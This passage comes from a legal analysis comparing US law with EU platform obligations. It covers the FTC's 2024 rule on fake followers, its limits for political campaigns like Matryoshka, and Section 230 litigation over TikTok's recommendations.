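American law has no general equivalent of Articles 34 and 35. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake followers, views and likes applies to people who misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose, so it probably doesn't cover a political campaign such as Matryoshka's. The rule also doesn't require platforms to look for fake accounts or keep those accounts' activity out of training data.

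Platforms may still face lawsuits over what they recommend. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects them from liability for what their users post. In 2022, a federal court held that the law protected TikTok in a case about children who had died attempting a dangerous challenge. Le and colleagues recount that an appeals court overturned that decision in 2024 because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own expression rather than its users'. This allowed claims against the company to proceed without proof that anyone had manipulated the recommender.
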